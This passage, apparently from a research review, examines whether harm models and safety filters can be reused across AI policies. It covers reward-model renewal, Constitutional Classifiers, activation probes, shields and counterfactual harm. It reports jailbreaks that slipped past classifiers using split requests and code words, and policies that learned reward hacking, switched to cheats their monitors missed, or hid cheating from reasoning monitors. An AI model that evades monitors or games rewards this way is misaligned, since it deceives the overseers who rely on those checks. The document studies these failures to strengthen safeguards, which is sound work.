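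Training on all the batches together worked best, with the largest lead at KL divergences between 50 and 200. A sample drawn from all the batches, equal in size to the newest batch, did slightly better than the newest batch alone but worse than the full pool. By the fourth round the full pool had four times as many labels as the newest batch, so quantity probably explains part of its lead. Developers who renew a harm model should still keep the old examples.

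Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the old reward models instead of the old labels. They combined the models by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score or averaging their parameters. With 70-million-parameter reward models, the combinations performed about as well as the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both performed much better, and by the fourth round they did almost as well as using the full pool of labels.

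Results also depended on which policy each round started from, and restarting from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When training instead continued from the previous round's policy, a policy that had badly over-optimised often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. A developer who finds a flaw in a harm model may therefore have to retrain the policy from an earlier version, because correcting the harm model will not necessarily remove the behaviour that the flawed one rewarded.

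Renewal reduced over-optimisation, but most set-ups improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained in the fourth. Repeated renewal is also not guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues relate the process to *performative prediction*, the study of models whose use changes the data they will later face. A theorem in that field guarantees steady convergence under retraining if, among other conditions, a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, since a slightly different reward model can lead to a very different policy.

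### Renewal without new labels

Real labels are expensive. For Safe RLHF, about 200 candidates took a labelling test, and only 70 matched the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time. Dai and colleagues then checked at least a tenth of every batch and accepted it only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels. They describe the financial cost as substantial. The cost per harmful example also rises as the policy improves. Labellers would need to check about 190 responses to find 100 harmful ones at Alpaca's rate of harmful responses, and about 4,100 at the final policy's rate. Red-teaming reduces this number but requires skilled labour.

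Several groups have therefore tried to renew the scorer without human input. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, a method that gives the reward model both the text of a response and the policy's *hidden states*, the numbers the policy's network computes internally as it processes the response. A small added layer extracts useful information from the hidden states and combines it with the reward model's own reading of the response. After every step of policy training, R2M updates only this layer and the final scoring step. For labels, it takes a group of responses to one prompt and treats the highest-scoring response as better than the lowest-scoring one, so the reward model learns from its own scores.

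On a fixed set of test pairs, the original reward model was 72.3% accurate. Adding the untrained layer lowered accuracy to about 69%, and training raised it to 77.4% with a Qwen policy and 78.6% with a Llama policy. On the summary task, the policy's win rate rose from 75.3% with the frozen reward model to 81.6% with R2M. In a chat test, the policy performed worse when random noise replaced the hidden states than it did with the frozen model, so the hidden states carried useful information.

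A simpler version of R2M, which had no access to hidden states and updated only the final scoring step, shows that a reward model that learns from its own scores can do worse than a frozen one. It did slightly better than the frozen model in chat, but on summaries the win rate fell from 75.3% to 66.9%. R2M is also very hard to reuse across policies, because its added layer works only with the hidden states of the policy it trained with.

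In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) assume that the updated policy writes better responses than the previous one, and they label the reward model's training data accordingly. Their policy reached a length-adjusted win rate of 54.1% on a chat benchmark, compared with 47.2% for a standard method that trains the policy repeatedly without updating the reward model.

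But suppose the policy has learned to add confident padding because the reward model overrates it. The newer responses will contain more padding, the program will label them as better, and the reward model will learn to score padding even higher. Shi and colleagues recognise that wrong labels can distort the reward model, so they discard pairs in which the previous reward model clearly preferred the older response. This removes some wrong labels, but it would not remove those that favour padding, because the previous reward model also overrated it. The same problem could arise with harm if a policy learned to phrase dangerous advice in a way that made the harm model underrate the danger.

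*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, a method that trains a reward model using labels only from old data. It also makes the model's internal representations of old and new outputs so similar that a second network can't tell them apart. If this works, harmful new outputs end up close to harmful old ones and get similar scores. With only ten labelled examples from a Chinese safety dataset and 130,000 unlabelled ones, DIAL raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%. In another test, policies had to answer harmless prompts that sounded dangerous and refuse truly dangerous ones. Policies trained with a reward model that DIAL adapted after every pass improved faster than those trained with a frozen one, and they did better on held-out prompts. Wu and Choudhury warn that the method can match the wrong groups. For a harm model, the worst case would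 be matching harmful new outputs with harmless old ones.

That second DIAL test is the only one of these experiments to train policies on harm-related prompts both with and without renewal. It counts wrongful refusals as well as harmful answers, so it doesn't isolate harm. Dai and colleagues measured harm but had no frozen cost model for comparison. The policies in the OCRM, iterated RLHF, R2M and Mutual-Taught experiments were trained to write good summaries or helpful answers. A supporter of reuse could accept all of those results and still argue that harm is different, because what counts as a dangerous answer varies less from task to task than what counts as a good one. The covariate-shift argument gives some reason to doubt this reply, since it requires only that the outputs change and the scorer be imperfect, but it doesn't establish how much accuracy a harm model loses.

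### Scores that change meaning between versions

Renewal also makes it harder to compare scores over time. Suppose the forum company's chatbot has an average harm score of 0.10 in January, the company retrains the classifier in April, and the average is 0.06 in June. The chatbot may have become safer, or the new classifier may give lower scores. Users of a public moderation tool face the same problem when its operator retrains it without telling them.

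The harmful-or-harmless labels fixed the zero of Safe RLHF's cost models, but nothing fixed the size of one unit. From the second round, the researchers also added a loss term that discouraged large scores. The limit of −3 therefore applied to different scales in the second and third rounds, and the third policy may have trained under an unintentionally stricter or looser standard than the second.

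A company can deal with this by keeping the old version and scoring the new outputs with both, although the old version may be less accurate on them. Dai and colleagues renewed their cost model in every round, but they still needed one fixed model to measure progress. They used a unified cost model to score Alpaca and all three later policies on the same prompts. They could train it only after the last round, because its training data included labels from all three rounds.

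## The case for using a shared harm model to filter outputs but not to train on

Dai and colleagues trained their unified cost model after the last round, so none of the four chatbots it scored had been trained to satisfy it. Supporters of the third view want to keep a shared harm model's score out of every training objective permanently, while still letting the model block outputs from any number of policies.

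An example with invented numbers shows why they want to keep the filter out of training. Suppose the forum company's chatbot gives 100 harmful answers in every 10,000, and a filter catches 90 of them, so ten reach users. The company then trains the chatbot against the same filter. The chatbot now gives only five harmful answers that the filter catches, but it still gives the ten that the filter misses, because training gave it no reason to stop. The chatbot is much safer on its own, with 15 harmful answers instead of 100. Yet users see as many harmful answers as before, and the filter's catch rate has dropped from 90% to 33%. Anyone who judged the chatbot by the number of flags would think that harm had fallen by 94%. If training also turns some of the answers the filter catches into ones it misses, users see more harm than before.

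The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers who train on the signal they use for monitoring soon become unable to tell what the system is doing. His essay is about the written reasoning of language models, but the argument also applies to harm scores.

The other main advantage of a filter is that a company can update it without retraining the policy if someone finds a way past it or the content rules change. A flaw in a training score is harder to undo because the policy has already learned from it, and Wolf and colleagues found that correcting the score may not be enough.

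### A filter built from one model to guard another

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The filter targeted *universal jailbreaks*, prompting strategies that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field.

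The filter starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In the chemical weapons version, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model without safety training writes prompts and answers for each category. The researchers then translate and paraphrase these, disguise them with known jailbreaking techniques, and add a large pool of harmless text to limit false alarms.

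Two language models are fine-tuned on this material to act as classifiers. One checks the user's prompt. The other checks the answer, estimating after every token (a word or part of a word) how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this version also refused too many harmless requests. A later one, fine-tuned from the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku and limited to chemical weapons, was more practical. The system refused over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts with this later version and 14% without it. The later version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage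 points and increased the computation needed to run the chatbot by 23.7%.

To change what this filter blocks, developers edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. This takes more work than changing the rules for Jiang and colleagues' model, which receives them as part of its input, but it leaves the guarded model unchanged.

A filter of this kind reads only text, so the same filter can guard different models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at Anthropic in which a classifier built from Claude 3.5 Haiku helped to guard Claude Sonnet 3.7 in one system and guarded Claude Opus 4 in another. The researchers doubted that changing the guarded model affected the results much, but they did not test this separately.

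A filter kept out of training still faces some optimisation pressure, because attackers also search for its mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that some attackers got past the older filter by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces. Others had the guarded model answer in code words that made sense only alongside the prompt, which the output classifier could not see. But these tricks also made the model less accurate. Two attacks of this type cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of hard science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. Anthropic could also respond by changing only the filter.

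### Probes inside the guarded model

The replacement was an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. A breach counted as serious if the attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Serious breaches fell from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 2 in 226,000, about half the rate, though two breaches are too few for a precise estimate. The exchange classifier also needed about 50% more compute than the older filter.

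To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues added a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier that reads the guarded model's *activations*, the numbers its network computes as it writes. At each token, the probe calculates

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations from every layer, w holds one learned weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The guarded model computes the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

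Each training label covers a whole exchange, but dangerous answers often open with harmless sentences, and ordinary training would teach the probe to flag those too. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word could not cause a whole answer to be flagged.

On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the probe did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the two scores worked much better than using either alone, and better than combining the Haiku classifier with a second external one.

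Combining filters helps most when they make different mistakes. If two filters each miss 2% of attacks, only 0.04% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 2% do when they miss the same attacks. Two external classifiers are language models trained on the same examples and given the same text, so a disguise that fools one is likely to fool the other. The probe was trained on the same examples too, but it uses the guarded model's activations instead of the text. To give a useful answer in code words, the guarded model has to represent what the words stand for, so its activations may contain a meaning that the text hides.

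This explanation is plausible, but Cunningham and colleagues did not test it. They did show that two external classifiers ranked the attacks more similarly to each other than the probe and an external classifier did. They chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to compare the combinations, which slightly inflates the results, but combining the probe and the Haiku classifier with equal weights worked nearly as well.

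In the final system, the probe checks every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends about 5.5% of them to an external classifier. The classifier's score counts for slightly less than half of the combined score. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system and found one serious breach but no universal jailbreak. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests.

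Cunningham and colleagues contrast this figure with the earlier 0.38%, but the difference does not come from the probe. Their rebuilt version of the older filter flagged only 0.073% of requests, and the exchange classifier alone flagged 0.038%. The clearest gain was that the final system used 3.5% as much computing as the rebuilt filter.

A probe is harder to reuse on another model because its weights are fitted to the activations of one network. Another model may have a different number of activations, and even if the number is the same, each one will probably represent something different. Further training can also shift a model's internal representations, so an updated version may need a new probe. Cunningham and colleagues used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 for their experiments and one on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the final system. The extra layer in Huang and colleagues' reward model had the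 same limitation.

A new probe takes little work to make, however, because developers can run the old labelled conversations through the new model and fit new weights. About a quarter of Anthropic's examples were enough. The same constitution and examples can therefore serve many policies, even though each probe serves only one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes designed to detect help with cyberattacks generalised broadly only when they had both a suitable design and varied training data. The paper also reports that pairing probes with a prompted language model gave the best accuracy while using little compute. Google now uses such probes on Gemini.

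### When the signal becomes part of training

The most direct tests of training against a monitor concern cheating on coding and arithmetic tasks, not harmful content. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, or earning the reward without doing the task. It is convenient to study because a program can check whether an answer works, so researchers know the true rate of cheating even when the monitor is wrong.

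*Steering RL Training*, an open benchmark, gives the best evidence in favour of training on the signal. Its policy, the small model Qwen3-4B, learned to solve programming problems in a setting where a loophole let it interfere with its own grading. Without any countermeasure, the policy found the loophole within about 100 training steps and ended up cheating on 79% of test problems. The benchmark then compared two ways of using a monitor. One was to subtract a penalty from the reward of every flagged answer. The other was *screening*, which drops flagged answers from the training data so that they have no influence. (Screening is a training method, unlike the filters above, which block answers in use.)

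With a perfect monitor, the policy almost never cheated after training with penalties, and cheated 0.9% of the time after training with screening. Penalties also worked better with imperfect monitors. Across all monitors, cheating rose sharply in four screening runs and one penalty run. A penalty makes cheating less likely, whereas screening only stops flagged cheats from being rewarded. Some related habits also kept becoming more common under screening, such as interfering with the grading while giving a correct answer. When monitors were inaccurate, however, training with penalties also penalized honest answers, and the policy then learned less about programming.

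A probe worked surprisingly well as a monitor. It was right only about 80% of the time during training, but none of the three runs that used it for penalties ended in cheating. A simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time did worse, averaging 15% cheating because of one bad run. The size of the penalty helps explain that run. It equaled the reward for a correct solution, so a cheat earned the same as an honest failure if it was caught and the full reward if it was missed. If the monitor catches 90% of cheats, cheating still earns a tenth of the full reward on average, more than an honest failure does.

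In some runs, the policy also seems to have exploited the monitor's flaws. In runs where cheating took over, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from the start to the end of training. In one of them, the policy's answers became unusually long, and the language model serving as the monitor was less accurate on long answers. There were too few runs to show that the policy had learned to evade the monitor.

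Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, show more clearly how training against a monitor can go wrong. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on an arithmetic game that it could cheat at in several ways. Their monitor caught every instance of one kind of cheat and none of the others. Without a countermeasure, the policy used the detectable cheat on most problems. When detected cheating was penalized, the policy stopped using that cheat and used a different one on about 26% of problems, up from 1.6% before this training. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. The monitor would have detected no cheating, so a developer relying on it could have concluded that the policy was honest.

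Their alternative, GRAFT, uses the monitor in training but keeps it out of the reward. It adds two sets of new parameters to the policy. Unflagged answers update both sets, while flagged answers update only one, which the researchers delete after training. The policy gains nothing by switching to a cheat that the monitor misses, because a detected cheat gets the same reward. After the deletion, cheating of all kinds was close to zero. In a version of the game that ruled out cheating, the policy solved about 16 percentage points more problems than it had before training. But the deletion can also remove useful skills, and it will not remove undetected cheating that the policy learned separately from the detected kind.

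Ward and colleagues deliberately chose settings in which penalties fail, and they do not estimate how common such settings are. Their results probably differ from the benchmark's because the monitors made different kinds of errors. The benchmark's simulated monitors made mistakes at random, so the policy could not learn which cheats would go undetected. Ward and colleagues' monitor had a consistent blind spot. A harm model is likely to have blind spots too. For instance, the forum classifier never learned to detect security holes, so a penalty based on its score would not discourage them.

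Google came across a related problem by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also covered the model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, the frequency of words associated with cheating fell by 61%, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheats that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The penalized run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Mowshowitz describes a similar result from OpenAI, whose reasoning models, under enough pressure, learned to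 hide their intentions while continuing to cheat.

These findings about reasoning may overstate the danger of training on a harm model. A policy can stop mentioning a cheat in its reasoning and still cheat in its solution. Dangerous instructions have to appear in the answer, where a harm model can evaluate them, so it is harder for a policy to hide them without making them less useful.

There is also good evidence that training on harm scores reduces harm. Dai and colleagues' experiment found a large drop in harmful responses, as judged by crowdworkers rather than a harm model. A developer who followed the third view strictly would give up this benefit and rely entirely on the filter. If the model's weights were released, anyone could run it without that filter.

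A less strict version of the view would let developers train on one harm model if they kept a second one out of training as a check. The two models have to make different mistakes, or a policy that learns to get past the first will often get past the second. Anthropic's results suggest that two text classifiers trained on the same examples are a poor pair for this purpose, and that a classifier and a probe are a better pair.

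### Training a policy to suit its filter

In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2026) argue the opposite, that developers should train the policy for the particular filter it will face. They agree that training a policy only to avoid being blocked is a mistake, because it tends to produce answers that score just under the threshold, where the filter is least reliable. Their method, *Boundary Guidance*, rewards the policy for staying away from the threshold on either side.

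The argument rests on a short theorem. Let t be the filter's score for an answer and τ the threshold at which it starts to block. Let U₀(t) be the average value of showing an answer with score t, and U₁(t) the average value of blocking it. Ball and Haupt assume that U₀ never rises as t increases, that U₁ never falls, and that the two are equal at τ. The value of the whole system is then

U(t) = max{U₀(t), U₁(t)}

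and it is lowest at τ. Below the threshold, the system shows the answer, which becomes less valuable as t rises towards τ. Above the threshold, the system blocks the answer, which becomes more valuable, or at least no less so, as t rises further.

With a threshold of 0.5, this leads to the reward

R(x, y) = u(x, y) + |t(x, y) − 0.5|

where u is a helpfulness score from a separate reward model. A borderline answer with t = 0.45 earns a bonus of 0.05, and a clearly safe one with t = 0.02 earns 0.48. A clearly unsafe answer with t = 0.98 also earns 0.48.

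The theorem does not require this symmetry. Suppose t is an accurate probability of harm, and showing a harmless answer is worth 1 and showing a harmful one −1. Then U₀ = 1 − 2t. If blocking a harmful answer is worth 1 and blocking a harmless one −1, the system's value is 2|t − 0.5|, which has the same shape as the bonus. But if blocking is worth 0 in either case, the value falls to zero at the threshold and stays there as t rises. The theorem's conditions still hold, but making a doubtful answer clearly harmful gains nothing. Using the bonus therefore means assuming that blocking a harmful answer is as good as showing a harmless one, and many developers would disagree.

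Ball and Haupt trained four policies on a mixture of jailbreak attempts, harmful questions and ordinary instructions, with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. GPT-4.1 then rated the answers that users would see. A blocked answer automatically received the best score for harm and the worst for helpfulness.

| Policy | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after | Harm before | Harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
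| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.13 | 2.26 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.63 | 2.66 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.77 | 2.71 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Harm fell for every policy. Helpfulness improved for the smallest policy and changed little for the others, with a slight drop for the largest that was not statistically significant. These results are encouraging, but each comes from a single training run. The comparison is also only with the same policies before this training, not with policies trained simply to avoid the filter, so it cannot show that staying away from the threshold works better than the practice Ball and Haupt criticise.

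A variant of the reward shows the danger of encouraging clearly unsafe answers. It dropped the helpfulness score and rewarded the policy for higher values of t whenever the user's prompt looked unsafe, on the theory that blatant answers would be easier to filter. Harm rose for three of the four policies, from 0.14 to 0.27 for the largest, and helpfulness fell for all of them. The policies refused less often and gave more explicit harmful answers, and the filter did not catch them all.

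The main version of Boundary Guidance does not push a policy this hard toward unsafe answers, because the policy can earn the same bonus with a safe one. When Ball and Haupt removed the helpfulness score from the reward, the smallest policy did this by refusing almost everything. But once an answer is over the threshold, the reward favours making it more clearly unsafe, which Ball and Haupt say is intended. The policy then depends on its filter to block such answers. Ball and Haupt's ratings count every blocked answer as harmless, so they don't measure how the policy would behave without a filter.

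Filters sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. While the 405 invited participants were attacking Anthropic's early version, a software error let them receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Such an error exposes what the policy wrote, and a policy trained with Boundary Guidance may have learned to make that text more blatantly harmful than an ordinary policy would.

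The dependence also weakens a main argument for filters, that a company can replace them without changing the policy. A new filter may have different blind spots, and answers that the old one scored far above its threshold could score below the new one's. Ball and Haupt leave the effect of changing the filter after training to future work.

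## Whether harm can be judged without knowing the policy or the objective

The case for reuse depends on harm being the same whichever policy causes it. This is plainly true of some harms. A person labelling a video can see that a robot has fallen without knowing what task it was doing. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) treats task success and failure as separate concepts, since a robot can avoid every failure without completing its task. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) leaves rewards out of its safety calculations.

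A label of this kind records what has already happened, while a cost critic's score is a prediction that depends on which policy acts next.

### The same step beside a ledge

Suppose a robot is about to take a step beside a ledge. The probability of a fall is 0.02 if a cautious policy controls the robot afterwards and 0.30 if a hurried policy does. The operator blocks any action with a risk above 0.10.

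A critic that learned from the cautious policy's runs scores the step 0.02 and allows it, which is correct for that policy. If the operator reuses the critic with the hurried policy, it still scores the step 0.02 and allows it, even though the step now leads to a fall almost a third of the time. The falls were labelled correctly, and more runs of the cautious policy wouldn't fix the error, because 0.02 is already the right score for that policy.

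A critic that learned from the hurried policy would make the opposite error and stop the cautious policy from taking a step it can manage safely. If half the training runs came from each policy, the score would be about 0.16, which is accurate for neither policy.

The objective matters for the same reason. The critic does not take the reward as an input, but a reward for speed makes a policy move faster. A new objective can therefore make an old critic wrong even if the definition of a fall stays the same.

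### Predicting the lowest achievable risk

One solution is to predict the risk on the assumption that the safest available actions follow. In the recursion given earlier, the average over the policy's next action becomes a minimum over all possible next actions:

Q_min(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[min Q_min(s′, a′) over all a′]

The formula no longer includes the policy, and it never included the objective, so the result depends only on how the world responds to the robot's actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) used values of this kind to build *shields*, which are programs that check each action a policy proposes and block those that are too risky.

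The weakness is the assumption about what follows. Suppose the safest possible policy would fall 1% of the time after the step beside the ledge, while the worst possible policy would walk straight off:

| Policy that continues after the step | Risk of a fall | Allowed under a limit of 0.10? |
|---|---|---|
| Safest possible | 0.01 | Yes |
| Cautious | 0.02 | Yes |
| Hurried | 0.30 | No |
| Worst possible | 1.00 | No |

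A lowest-risk critic allows the step for every policy, including the hurried one. The 2018 paper mentions the more conservative choice of assuming the worst decisions afterwards, but this would block almost every action near a ledge.

A shield also checks the later steps, so it would restrain the hurried robot somewhat, but small risks add up. Suppose each of five steps carries an 8% chance of a fall, and after each one the robot could stop with no further risk. The lowest achievable risk from taking each step is then 8%, so the shield allows all five. A robot that takes them all falls with probability 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34%. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both acknowledge that their shields ignore risk already taken. The first paper's shield ignores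 it to keep the computation manageable.

Keeping a running total of the risk would help but not fully solve the problem. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can both guarantee a limit on the probability of harm and leave every acceptable policy alone. This holds even if the shield has a perfect model of the world and a full record of the robot's past.

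Their proof uses a small example. A coin toss sends a robot to a left or a right room. Each room offers one harmless action and one that certainly causes a fall, and the limit on the probability of falling is 0.5. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one room, whichever it is, falls half the time, which is acceptable. A shield that never interferes with an acceptable policy must therefore allow the dangerous action in both rooms. But then it also allows a policy that takes the dangerous action in both rooms and always falls. When the robot is in the left room, the shield can't distinguish this policy from the acceptable one that takes the dangerous action only there, because the two differ only in what the robot would have done in the right room.

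For this kind of limit, harm can't be judged without knowing the policy or the objective unless the operator accepts either some extra harm or some needless blocking. The conflict disappears if the limit is zero, but in most real settings almost every action carries some risk.

Heck and colleagues tested both compromises. A pessimistic shield, which uses the worst case for everything it can't observe, kept within the limit but allowed only the actions that a zero-tolerance shield would allow. An optimistic shield, which uses the best case, blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. They got better results by building a shield up gradually from a record of situations and the actions taken in them. This shield was guaranteed to stay within the limit and allowed considerably more actions, though it can need a very large record. This looks much like renewal. Once such a shield has made room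 for one policy's risks, it may have no room left for those of another policy.

Another option is to make the assumption of safe behaviour true. *Online Shielding* describes control systems that keep a trusted backup controller and switch to it before the main policy reaches a state that the backup can't handle. A critic for such a system only has to predict what happens under the backup. The operator can then replace the main policy without retraining the critic, as long as the robot and its surroundings stay the same.

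### Harm compared with what would otherwise have happened

Even a complete record of outcomes can omit information needed to judge harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Both have a survival rate of 80%. Treatment 1 kills no one, but half of the patients killed by treatment 2, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered untreated.

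Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action as the amount by which it leaves a person worse off than a default action would have:

h(a, x, y) = E[max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))]

Here a is the action taken, x is the context and y is the outcome. The default action is ā, and y* is the outcome ā would have produced for the same person. U measures how good an outcome is for that person. The average is over the possible values of y*, given what actually happened. If survival is worth 1, death is worth 0 and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

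They call an objective *factual* if it depends only on the context, the action and the outcome, as ordinary rewards and costs do. Their main theorem is that any factual objective becomes harmful under some change in how actions lead to outcomes. An objective is harmful if a policy can maximise it while choosing an action that does more harm than an alternative and is no better for people on average.

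In a simplified version of the argument, a doctor must choose between drugs A and B. The survival rate is 50% with either drug or with no treatment. In one world, drug A has no effect, so its harm is 0. In another, it saves everyone who would have died and kills everyone who would have lived, so its harm is 0.5. In both worlds, survival on drug B is unrelated to survival without treatment, so its harm is 0.25. Drug A is therefore less harmful than drug B in the first world but more harmful in the second. Because the survival rates are the same in both worlds, any factual objective must rank the drugs the same way in both, and it can lead to the wrong choice in at least one.

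Retraining doesn't help, because new data from the second world would look just like data from the first. The theorem applies equally to a harm model trained yesterday on the current policy's outcomes, so it gives no reason to prefer retraining over reuse.

Richens and colleagues also used their definition to choose a dose of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a model fitted to pooled trial data to predict how much symptoms improve at each dose, and measured harm against a dose of zero. The dose with the highest expected improvement minus λ times the expected harm was 19.3 mg a day with λ = 0 and 17.3 mg with λ = 100. Near the most effective dose, taking a little more of the drug barely changes the average improvement but sharply increases the harm to patients who would have done better without it. They found that a lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90% while reducing the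 improvement by only 2%.

The absolute amounts are small, however. With the published parameters, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of about 10 points. This is why λ has to be so large to affect the dose.

### What the counterfactual result assumes

The theorem proves that a damaging shift exists, not that it is likely, so a developer can't infer from it how often a given harm model will fail. It also assumes that, for any two actions, which one is better depends on the outcome. This assumption is not very demanding.

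Calculating counterfactual harm requires much stronger assumptions. No trial can observe the same patient both with and without a drug, so the calculation needs a causal model to fill in the missing outcome, and Richens and colleagues assume that no hidden factor distorts it. Without such a model, survival rates give only an upper bound on harm. In the example of the two treatments, the bound is the smaller of the share who would survive untreated (50%) and the share who die when treated (20%). It is 20% for both, so it doesn't distinguish them.

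*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) extends the idea to sequences of decisions and has the same difficulty. In its example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Always choosing surgery gives the best total outcome, 30, but half of the time it leaves a patient worse off than medication would have. Switching to medication at the second point lowers the total to 29 and the rate of harm to a quarter. To estimate such rates from real data, the method needs the correlation between a patient's outcomes under the two treatments. This correlation can't be estimated from the data, so the paper recommends trying a range of values.

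The default action is also a choice. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's rival definition considers every action the doctor could have taken. By their measure, treatment 1 does cause harm, because some of the patients who die on it would have lived on treatment 2. Richens and colleagues reply that medicine normally compares a drug with no treatment. They also accept that different questions need different defaults, and that the person asking must supply one.

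The theorem gives no reason to expect a classifier that only labels text to fail. If the content rules forbid racial slurs, a comment either contains one or does not, regardless of what would have happened otherwise.

Some content rules do involve a comparison, though. OpenAI's newer test, described earlier, is whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harm, which depends on what the user could have done without it. A set of instructions might lower the barrier considerably in one year and hardly at all in the next, once the instructions are widely available. A frozen classifier would give them the same score both times, even though their effect had changed without any change in the policy or the objective.

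### When a score gives a policy nothing to learn from

A harm model can also be right about every response and still be of little use for training a particular policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this with *reward variance*, which measures how widely a scorer's scores vary over the responses that a policy writes to a prompt:

Var(r) = E[(r(x, y) − r̄)²]

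Here r̄ is the policy's average score on prompt x, and E averages over its own responses.

Suppose half of a chatbot's answers to some prompt are abusive and score 1 on the forum company's classifier, while the other half score 0. The average is 0.5 and every score is 0.5 away from it, so the variance is 0.25. If all of the coding assistant's answers score 0, the average and variance are both 0.

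Reinforcement learning favours responses that score above the policy's average. A penalty based on the classifier can therefore steer the chatbot away from abuse, but it gives the coding assistant no training signal, because all its answers get the same score. That is fine if all the answers are harmless, but not if some contain the security holes that this classifier misses.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward's variance raised to the power −1/3. If a harm model scores each answer 0 or 1 and only one answer in a hundred is abusive, the variance is 0.0099. Other things equal, the minimum time is then about three times as long as it would be if half the answers were abusive. Even an accurate harm model will therefore tend to improve a policy more slowly as the policy becomes safer.

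By their Theorem 3, the best scorer can depend on the policy. Suppose a prompt has two good answers, P and Q. One scorer gives a high score only to P, and the other only to Q. A policy that often writes P but almost never writes Q learns quickly from the first scorer and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that often writes Q but almost never writes P. If a policy writes Q at most once in T² responses, the minimum training time with the second scorer grows in proportion to T. The two kinds of policy start out equally good on average, so the difference isn't due to one being more capable.

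Each scorer in this example overlooks a good answer, but Razin and colleagues also show that even a scorer that ranks every response correctly can train a policy arbitrarily slowly, if its scores for the policy's likely responses are almost equal. In one experiment, they took the reward model that stood in for human judgement and shrank the gaps between its scores without changing their order. Early in training, the policy improved more slowly with this perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones that spread their scores more widely. With longer training, however, the true reward levelled off sooner under the less accurate models and sometimes fell.

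The proof of Theorem 3 simplifies training by treating the probability of each response as separately adjustable and by using exact averages instead of samples. Experiments with ordinary language models still support the theorem's conclusion. Razin and colleagues trained models from the Pythia and Llama families with four public reward models, and the reward model that produced the best policy differed between language models. One of the four had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to improve as much. None of these experiments was specifically about harm.

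The problem is also specific to training. Razin and colleagues prove that when a system only picks the best of several samples, a scorer that ranks responses perfectly is optimal for any policy, because even tiny gaps between scores are enough to identify the best response.

### What this means for each kind of harm model

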